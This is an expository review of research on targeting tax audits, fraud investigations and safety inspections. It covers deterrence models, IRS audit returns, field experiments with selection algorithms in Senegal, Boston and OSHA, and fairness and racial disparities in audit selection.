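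The same reasoning applies to investigators' bonuses. Under the best policy, hit rates differ between groups of customers, so a fixed bonus for each fraud found would draw investigators to the groups with the highest hit rates. The paper proposes a bonus that is inversely proportional to the group's hit rate. For example, investigators could earn €20 for each fraud found in a group with a 50% hit rate and €50 in a group with a 20% hit rate, so that they earn an average of €10 per audit in both.

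Dionne and colleagues applied the model to car insurance claims at a large European company, where 8% of claims were fraudulent, the average claim was €1,284 and an audit cost €280. They used 13 red flags, which can occur in 8,192 combinations. The best cut-off sent 9.2% of claims to investigators, including 67% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones. Of these audits, 58% found fraud. On 500,000 claims, the cut-off would save €21 million of the €51 million lost to fraud.

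These figures assume that audits deter nobody, because the company's data didn't show how fraud responds to audits. The paper also gives a formula for deterrence, and in one version the number of false claims is proportional to the chance of escaping an audit. A 67% audit probability would therefore eliminate two thirds of the fraud. The same cut-off would save about €38 million, but the hit rate would fall to about 31%. An insurer that saw only the hit rate might think its model had got worse.

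The flags may also work less well in practice than in these calculations. The sample of frauds includes claims that investigators only suspected, and the researchers removed 55 doubtful claims from the comparison group, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

Fraudsters may learn to avoid some flags. Suppose a flag appears on 40% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. If half of the fraudsters avoid it, it still appears on 20% of fraudulent claims, so it remains useful. If three quarters avoid it, it appears on 10% of both kinds of claim and becomes useless. An insurer should therefore check whether a flag still separates recent fraudulent claims from honest ones, and needn't drop it as soon as some fraudsters know about it.

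### Several targets and one inspection

Offenders may also choose among several targets. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) consider a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital can inspect only one of several targets. It announces the probability of inspecting each, and the employee then picks the target with the highest expected gain.

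Suppose a celebrity's record is worth €300 to the employee, a neighbour's €200 and a stranger's €50, and the fine is €100. The hospital should inspect access to the celebrity's record with probability 4/7 and the neighbour's with probability 3/7. Each is then worth about €71 to the employee after allowing for the risk of being caught. The stranger's record is worth less than that even if it is never inspected, so inspecting it would waste effort. If looking at the celebrity's record does more harm, the hospital can shift slightly more inspection to it so that the employee prefers the neighbour's.

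One inspection isn't enough to deter all three violations at this fine. At a fine of €350, the required probabilities are 46%, 36% and 12.5%, which add up to 95%, so the hospital can deter all three. But Blocki and colleagues assume that high fines also do harm by creating a fearful workplace.

The hospital therefore has to choose the fine and the probabilities together. For any given fine, it can find the best probabilities by solving a set of linear programs. But its payoff can rise and fall several times as the fine increases, so a search that moves the fine in whichever direction helps could stop at the wrong value. As in the example, every target the employee doesn't choose gets either no inspection or just enough to make it as attractive as the chosen one. The paper's algorithm uses this pattern to limit the combinations it checks, so it can quickly get as close to the best solution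 as the hospital wants. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), covers several inspectors who may lack the expertise or authority to audit certain targets.

### When the budget is too small

Das and colleagues model people who report a type, such as an income bracket, and receive a payment that depends on the report. The office commits to an audit probability for each reported type, and an audit always detects a false report. If several outcomes are stable, Das and colleagues assume that people settle on the worst one for the office.

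In one of its examples, scaled here to euros, half of the applicants are entitled to €100 and half to €200. A liar who claims €200 and is audited loses that payment and a further €200. Compared with telling the truth, a successful lie gains €100 and a failed one loses €300, so a 25% chance of an audit is again enough to deter lying. The office never needs to audit people who claim €100.

With 100 applicants and 20 audits, there are two stable outcomes. If everyone is honest, only 50 people claim €200, and the office can audit 40% of them, so nobody wants to lie. If all 100 claim €200, the chance of an audit is only 20%, and lying pays. Lying starts to pay when more than 80 people claim the higher payment.

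Das and colleagues prove that everyone claiming the highest payment is a stable outcome whenever the budget is at or below

n × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest,

where n is the number of people. Here, that is 100 × €100/€400 = 25 audits. No policy in their model can rule this outcome out with fewer audits, even if it adapts to the reports. With 26 audits, a liar faces at least a 26% chance even if everyone claims €200, so the office can rule it out by concentrating its audits on those claims.

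This result differs from the first example, where 20 audits deterred 80 of 100 people, because Das and colleagues' office has to treat everyone with the same report alike. If it could set priorities, it could promise 80 applicants that any €200 claim they make will have at least a 25% chance of an audit. That takes at most 20 audits, so the promise is credible and those 80 stay honest. If half of them are entitled to €200, the office needs only ten audits for them. It can use the other ten on the remaining applicants, who make at most 20 claims and are also deterred, because each claim has at least a 50% chance of an audit. An office with a small budget can therefore gain a lot from a public order of priority, if the law lets it treat similar claims differently.

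When the office can buy as many audits as it wants at a fixed price, Das and colleagues find that adapting to the reports is no better than using fixed probabilities, provided that penalties don't rise faster than payments in percentage terms. The office should set the probabilities slightly above the threshold. In the same example, where an audit costs €100, the office's payoff per applicant jumps from €25 to nearly €188 as the probability passes 25%.

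Stopping every lie isn't always worthwhile. In the paper's simulations with three types, when most people were entitled to the highest payment, the best policy was to let everyone claim it.

### How much audits deter in practice

The best evidence on how deterrence affects the return to audits comes from the US. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, combined IRS records of what in-person audits cost and collected with data on the taxes people paid afterwards. They estimate that an additional $1 spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

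In an earlier version, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) explain how they reached these figures. Audits for tax years 2010 to 2014 raised $2.17 for each dollar spent, before counting any later revenue. The costs include management, buildings and technology, and auditors' wages for time spent on audits made up only 20% of the total. An audit cost an average of $5,218 in the bottom half of the income distribution and $15,170 in the top 0.1%, but revenue rose faster than cost. Audits of the bottom half returned $0.96 per dollar spent, while audits of the top 0.1% returned $6.29.

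An additional audit returns more than the average one, because about 27% of costs would stay fixed in a large expansion. Revenue per hour of auditing hardly changed when audit rates fell by 40% over the period, although additional audits might be expected to find less as the office works down the list. The IRS had cut audits at all income levels, and it tells auditors in its guidelines to balance their caseloads by criteria other than revenue, so the audits it dropped were about as productive as those it kept.

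Boning and colleagues measured later revenue by comparing people the IRS had picked for random audits with similar people it hadn't. The audited people paid more tax for at least 14 years. The present value of the additional tax was 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. This is plausible given studies from other countries, which found yearly effects of 20% to 35% of the initial revenue. At a 3% discount rate, an effect of 28% a year for 14 years adds up to about 3.2 times the initial revenue.

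The table shows the return to an additional dollar of audit spending. The initial returns for the middle two groups are worked out from the totals.

| Income group | Initial revenue | Including later revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $1.31 | just over $5 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | about $3 | almost $13 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | about $4.30 | $18.20 |
| Top 0.1% | $8.62 | $36.00 |

Counting later revenue leaves the order of the groups unchanged, because later revenue was about the same multiple of initial revenue at all income levels. It widens the dollar gaps between the groups and strengthens the case for more audits overall. The totals for the top 1% are less certain, since they assume that the 3.2 multiple also applies there, where the data were too sparse to measure it precisely.

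The order would change if audits deterred high earners less. An earlier study by DeBacker and co-authors found no positive effect of audits on later taxes in the top fifth of incomes. If that were right, an additional dollar spent on audits would return more in the bottom half of incomes (just over $5) than in the 90th to 99th percentiles (about $3). Boning and colleagues attribute that finding to a failure to adjust for the years since the audit. People with an unusually high income in one year tend to earn less in later years, so their taxes fall whether or not they are audited.

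The 3.2 multiple comes from random audits, while the IRS picks most of its audits because the returns look suspicious. People who cheat deliberately may respond differently from people who make mistakes. An office that uses the multiple to rank individual cases should also consider whether each taxpayer will file similar returns in future. An audit of someone who has just sold a business and retired may bring in a large sum once and little afterwards.

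### Whether offenders know the rule

The models assume that people know the audit probability and compare expected gains, but few taxpayers could say how likely an audit is. Blocki and colleagues defend the assumption on security grounds, arguing that an audit system should work even if offenders know how it operates. Their argument is sensible for professional fraudsters, who can learn the rule from which of their many attempts succeed.

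For other people, the perceived chance of an audit matters more than the true one. In the first example, someone who thinks the chance is 30% stays honest even if it is really 5%, and publishing the true figure would encourage her to cheat. An office therefore has a reason to keep its audit rate quiet if people overestimate it, and should publicise the rate if they underestimate it.

Dionne and colleagues extend their model to people who start with a guess about the audit rate and revise it when they hear what happened to other false claims. Their main results still hold, because more audits lead to more stories about audits. But a handful of stories can give the wrong impression of the audit rate. If someone hears about five false claims, the chance that none of them led to an audit is 24% when the audit rate is 25%, and 3% when it is 50%. Raising the audit rate may therefore deter people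 only gradually, and some of them not at all.

Moral costs also weaken the case for concentrating audits. With equal 20% chances, cheating brings in €20 on average, so it tempts only people whose moral cost is below €20. If the 100 people's moral costs are spread evenly between €0 and €100, 20 of them cheat. The plan that gives 80 people a 25% chance also leaves 20 people cheating, all in the group that faces no audits. If moral costs are instead spread between €20 and €100, equal chances deter everyone, while the concentrated plan still leaves 20 people cheating. An office therefore needs to know how fraud responds to different audit rates before deciding whether to concentrate its audits.

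The results from Boning and colleagues come from taxes people actually paid, so they don't depend on what people know or how they calculate. But they measure only how an audit changes the behaviour of the person audited, which could reflect a better understanding of the tax rules as well as fear of another audit. They don't show how the risk of an audit affects everyone else, which is the effect the deterrence condition describes. An office could measure this effect by announcing different audit rates in randomly chosen districts and comparing the tax that people there report.

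## Results from tax audits and inspections

An agency can test a selection model by letting it choose some of the cases its staff work on. Estimating from past records what a model would have found is much cheaper, but it assumes that staff would inspect the model's cases just as they inspect their own. Such estimates suggest large gains for US safety inspections and Italian tax audits. But when models chose cases for staff to inspect, results did not improve for restaurant inspections in Boston and were worse for tax inspections in Senegal.

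### Safety inspections in the United States

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces, listed the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates, and put the next 7,000 or so on a second list. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, it entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel used this lottery in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) to measure the effect of an inspection. They compared 6,977 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists in which the lottery assigned an inspection with 9,164 in which it didn't.

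On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Within four years of the listing year, the programme's inspectors had inspected 78% of the assigned workplaces and 28% of the others, so comparing the two groups directly understates the effect of an inspection. If each inspection prevents 2.4 injuries, a difference of 50 percentage points in inspection rates produces a difference of only 1.2 injuries per workplace.

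The lottery provides experimental evidence on inspections, but the results on targeting are retrospective. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted effects, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, they estimate the largest gain at 16,000 fewer injured workers and almost $1 billion in social benefits over the decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

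OSHA could not have used data from later years, so Johnson and colleagues also fitted their models to the 2001 to 2006 lists and applied them to the 2007 to 2010 lists. Assigning an inspection prevented an estimated 0.79 serious injuries a year when targeting was based on predicted injuries and 0.59 when it was based on predicted effects. The standard errors were 0.37 and 0.32, so these results don't show that either method is better.

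Ranking by risk works here, although it did badly in the retention campaigns and the student aid experiment. This may be because inspections prevent a similar share of injuries at every workplace. If the share is always 9%, ranking workplaces by predicted injuries gives the same order as ranking them by prevented injuries, and injuries are easier to predict than the effects of inspections.

Some of the gain may come from using the number of injuries instead of the injury rate. A site with 1,000 employees and five serious injuries a year per 100 employees has 50 injuries a year, while a site with 50 employees and 12 per 100 has six. OSHA's rule puts the small site first because its rate is higher, but a 9% reduction prevents 4.5 injuries a year at the large site and about 0.5 at the small one. If large sites take much longer to inspect, OSHA should compare injuries prevented per hour of inspection.

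The main weakness is that employers report their own injuries. An inspection can raise the count by leading an employer to keep better records, or lower it by leading the employer to hide injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues therefore focus on serious injuries, where reporting errors are smaller. About 15% of the sample has no injury data after the lottery, but this share was about the same whether or not an inspection was assigned.

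The lottery also covered only workplaces with high injury rates, so it doesn't show what inspections would achieve elsewhere. Workplaces didn't know they were on a list until an inspector arrived. If OSHA announced a new targeting rule, employers might respond in ways that don't appear in the old data.

### Tax audits in Italy

Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, used the tax returns and audit records of all Italian sole proprietors. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by up to 39%.

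This would require the new audits to be far better than average. Suppose 1,000 audits find €1 million in total, or €1,000 each. To raise the total by €390,000 by replacing 100 of them, each new audit would have to find €3,900 more than the one it replaces. That is possible, because a few people account for much of the money in most tax data. But the result would then depend heavily on predictions for a small number of returns, and the highest predictions tend to be too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

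The study used data from taxpayers whom officials had chosen to audit, rather than from random audits. Officials may have chosen them for reasons missing from the records, and the method is meant to correct for this. Only a trial in which officials audited the taxpayers the algorithm selected could confirm the gain.

The money taxpayers paid back would rise by 29%, less than the 39% rise in detected evasion. If both figures refer to the same selection, the tax office would collect about 7% less per euro of detected evasion than it does now. An office that wants to raise revenue should therefore train its model on money collected, since auditing a bankrupt shopkeeper who hid €50,000 may bring in less than auditing a solvent one who hid €10,000.

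### Tax audits in Senegal

Until 2018, inspectors chose all of Senegal's tax audits of firms. The tax administration then agreed to use a risk score to select about half the programme in the participating tax offices. In the design described in *How To Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), inspectors submitted their own choices first. The researchers then ranked the firms in each office by risk score and usually added as many firms as the inspectors had chosen. Each method supplied half of the full audits, in which a team visits the firm. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, the researchers also chose a small share of firms at random.

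The latest version of the score used ten warning signs. Four were discrepancies between a firm's tax return and other records, as when a firm reports less turnover than its customs records and government contracts imply. The other six were anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. The researchers chose the weights themselves, giving discrepancies more weight because an anomaly may only mean that a firm is badly run. They then added up the scores over four years.

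They preferred this formula to machine learning because inspectors could understand it and there were few digital records of past audits to train a model on. In early tests, a random forest predicted past evasion about as well as the warning signs did.

Audits selected by an algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those selected by inspectors, and they detected 47% less evasion, according to *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

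These results changed considerably as better data came in. The 2022 version used incomplete outcomes and found that the two methods detected similar amounts relative to firms' turnover. In 2024, Brockmeyer reported that the methods also detected similar amounts of money, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff. Another version from 2025 by Bachas and colleagues gives the algorithm's shortfall as 89% instead of 47%. Both numbers may describe the same gap, because if inspectors' audits detect 89% more than the algorithm's, the algorithm's detect 47% less.

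In a review for the World Bank, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) ran the code for *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but doesn't address weaknesses in the experiment itself.

The most important weakness is that inspectors knew which cases the algorithm had chosen and which they or their managers had. The administration told them to treat all cases alike and suggested an order that mixed the two kinds, but it couldn't enforce that order, and it left pay and promotion unchanged. An inspector who distrusted the algorithm could postpone its cases or work on them less thoroughly. The experiment therefore measures how well the algorithm worked with these inspectors, which the tax office needs to know before adopting it, but not how much evasion equally careful audits would have found.

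### Restaurant inspections in Boston

In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with the Boston department that inspects restaurant hygiene and compared inspectors' own choices with two rankings of restaurants. One ranking used each restaurant's average number of violations in past inspections, and the other used a random forest with more data.

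The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), found that both rankings predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors did. The simple average did well, which suggests that a department can get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet. But the better predictions did not lead to better decisions, because inspectors often overrode the rankings.

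Inspectors had some legitimate reasons to depart from the rankings. A ranking by violations ignores travel time, for example, and a department may want to visit every restaurant at least once a year. Kim and colleagues found that inspectors departed from the rankings partly to serve other objectives, but did not serve those objectives substantially better overall. If that is right, inspectors found fewer violations by overriding the rankings, without gaining much in return.

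Inspectors can lose much of the benefit of a ranking by overriding it. Suppose they find an average of six violations per restaurant when they choose where to go, and would find nine at the top-ranked restaurants. If they follow the ranking for a third of their visits, the average rises only to seven. It doesn't rise at all if they would have visited those restaurants anyway.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a pilot in one department. Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 departments about how they use their decision authority, but interviews can't show whether following a ranking more closely would have improved results elsewhere.

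### Why algorithms did better in some places than others

Inspectors may know things that aren't in the data. A Senegalese inspector who specialises in one industry or district may have noticed that a firm's warehouse is much busier than its tax return suggests. Other records, such as customs data or government payments, were available for only about 28% of taxpayers. Bachas and colleagues' preliminary results show that the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such records and less likely at firms without them. The Italian researchers had returns and audits for every sole proprietor in the country, so their model had much more data to learn from.

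Officials' knowledge doesn't always give them an advantage over a model. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied property valuation for taxes, also in Senegal, and attribute the gaps in performance there to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. The results plausibly differ because a property's value depends largely on features anyone can record, such as size and location, while a firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of its records. Taxpayers who owed the same amount didn't mind whether an algorithm or an official had made the decision.

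How closely staff follow the model matters as much as how well it predicts. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, a review of recent evidence, concludes that implementation was the main bottleneck in Senegal. Bachas and colleagues instead emphasise inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Low completion alone would not explain why the algorithm's completed audits found less than the inspectors' did. But less thorough work on the algorithm's audits could explain both the low completion and the smaller findings, and the experiment can't rule that out.

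A tax office could test whether inspectors find less in the algorithm's cases because of their attitude to the algorithm or because the cases are worse. It would not tell inspectors whether the algorithm or a colleague chose each case. If the difference then disappeared, the inspectors' attitude had caused it, but if they still found less, the algorithm had picked worse cases. Hiding who chose a case is easier when inspectors work on cases that colleagues chose, because they would recognise their own.

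The choice of outcome measure can also determine which method looks better. Comparing only completed audits can mislead when inspectors choose which ones to complete. Suppose an algorithm lists 100 firms, of which 50 owe €2,000 each and 50 owe nothing, and inspectors can tell them apart and audit only the 50 that owe money. The inspectors' own list has 100 firms that owe €1,500 each, and they audit them all. The algorithm's list yields more per completed audit (€2,000 versus €1,500) but less in total (€100,000 versus €150,000).

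Firm size also affects how much money each selection method brings in. In the 2022 results from Senegal, the firms inspectors chose had declared turnover 53% larger on average than the firms the algorithm chose. If both methods find unpaid tax equal to 10% of turnover, they look equally good at finding dishonest firms, but the inspectors' choices bring in 53% more money per audit. If those larger firms take twice as long to audit, the algorithm's choices bring in more per hour.

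### How the objective decides who is audited

A tax office that wants few wasted audits will audit different taxpayers than an office that wants to find the most money. The table shows three invented types of taxpayer.

| Taxpayer | Chance of underpayment | Average sum if underpaid | Cost of an audit | Expected sum | Expected sum per euro spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker claiming a tax credit | 60% | €1,000 | €100 | €600 | €6 |
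| Shop owner | 50% | €8,000 | €1,000 | €4,000 | €4 |
| Investor | 30% | €50,000 | €5,000 | €15,000 | €3 |

A model that predicts whether someone has underpaid ranks the worker first, while a model that predicts how much ranks the investor first. Dividing the predicted amount by the cost of the audit puts the worker first again, because the office can check her return cheaply by post. If the budget is the only limit and there are enough workers like her, auditing them brings in the most money, as the payoff-per-hour rule implies. Some people would still object to a system that selects poor people for audits because their audits cost less.

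In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues worked with the IRS to simulate different models for selecting audits, using data from random audits from 2010 to 2014. When the model predicted only whether a taxpayer had underreported, making it more flexible and accurate shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the amount underreported instead shifted audits strongly towards high-income taxpayers and increased revenue. Focusing narrowly on return on investment, which takes the cost of audits into account, moved audits back towards lower-income taxpayers.

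Adding constraints to the yes-or-no model to even out audits across income groups reduced some of the disparities but made the model perform much worse. Changing what the model predicts worked better because it shifted audits toward higher-income taxpayers and also found more money. The simulation did not account for how taxpayers would respond to the change.

Boning and colleagues found high returns from audits of high earners, but their figures cover only in-person audits, which cost much more than checks by post. Their results therefore don't show whether an office should expand those audits or its postal checks of low-income people.

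Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, use a broader definition of payoff to select audits. Using all income tax returns in Pakistan, they estimate three effects for each taxpayer: the tax an audit would recover immediately, the long-run change in tax paid, and the extra cost to the office. Pakistan chose its audits completely at random in some years, so these estimates avoid the usual problem of selective labels. The long-run effect is still hard to estimate for one person, so including it in the ranking adds noise.

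Changing a model's data can redirect inspections even if its objective stays the same. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, found that using big data to target food safety inspections would move enforcement away from minority and immigrant areas. If customers in some areas write fewer online reviews, for example, a model that searches reviews for complaints will flag fewer restaurants there. Those restaurants would face fewer fines, but their customers would get less protection. Whether more inspections help a group therefore depends on whether its members mostly benefit from them, as diners do, or mostly bear the burden, as people facing tax audits do.

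### Audit rates by race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then estimated the difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers with two methods, one that tends to understate it and one that tends to overstate it.

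Suppose, for example, that the IRS audits 1.5% of Black taxpayers and 0.5% of others, and that there are two equally large areas, one 80% Black and the other 20%. The audit rate is 1.3% in the first area and 0.7% in the second. A researcher who sees only these area rates can estimate the rate for Black taxpayers by averaging them, weighting each area by its share of Black taxpayers, which gives 1.18%. The same calculation for other taxpayers gives 0.82%. The estimated difference is 0.36 percentage points instead of the true 1 point because the method assigns everyone in an area the same audit rate.

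The other method draws a straight line through the two areas' audit rates. The audit rate rises by 0.6 points when the Black share rises by 60 points, so the line predicts a one-point difference between an area with only Black taxpayers and one with none. Here, that equals the actual difference between Black and other taxpayers. But if the IRS also audited everyone in the area with the larger Black share more often for some other reason, the line would be steeper and would overstate the difference.

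With these two methods, Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range assumes that one method underestimates the disparity and the other overestimates it. They checked this assumption using North Carolina voter records, which include people's race.

An important source of the gap was the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low-income workers. Among people who claimed it, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. In simulations of different selection rules for these claimants, selecting for the largest total underpayment did not lead to higher audit rates for Black claimants, but giving priority to wrongly claimed credits did.

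Neither kind of rule uses race, but they target different kinds of underpayment. Someone can underpay by claiming a credit for a child who doesn't qualify or by hiding business income. A rule that counts only wrongly claimed credits never selects a return for hidden income, even if more money is at stake. Counting all underpaid tax equally would lower the audit rate for Black taxpayers without reducing the revenue detected by the same number of audits. However, it would also lead to more audits of business income, which take more time and skill than checking a credit by mail. The extra cost of the fairer rule would therefore be mainly for staff, and the IRS could do fewer audits with the same budget.

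The IRS largely accepted the finding. In May 2023, its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates than their share of the population would suggest. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits. Elzayn and colleagues' estimates cover audits from before this change, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

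### Models that tax agencies use now

In a survey by the International Growth Centre and an association of Commonwealth tax administrators, 80% of tax authorities had introduced AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so. The survey covers all uses of AI, including chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions, so the share that uses AI to choose audits may be much smaller.

One of the largest reported gains comes from customs inspections in Paraguay. Inspectors there find fraud in 18% of the shipments they check. With a new risk algorithm, they would find it in an estimated 73%, while doing about 70% fewer full inspections. Instead of finding 180 frauds in 1,000 inspections, they would find 219 in about 300, and many more honest importers would avoid a full inspection. But the hit rate doesn't measure fraud in shipments that nobody opens, and the experience of other customs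 offices suggests that the rate could fall as smugglers adapt, unless some inspections remain random.

In India, a model accurately identified "ghost firms", fake companies that sell false invoices to help others evade tax, but using it to choose inspections did not significantly increase the money collected. According to the International Growth Centre, this was because the model learned from signs of fraud that only partly matched what the law allows officials to act on, and because audit teams lacked the time and resources to follow up its findings.

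Ecuador's tax authority had more success when it approached the customers of ghost firms instead. It identified firms that had used false invoices and asked them to correct their returns, and within three months they had paid back $20.6 million. Asking for a correction takes much less work than an audit, so this approach suits an agency with more good leads than auditors. The approach depends on clear evidence, because a firm has little reason to pay if it doubts the tax office can prove anything.
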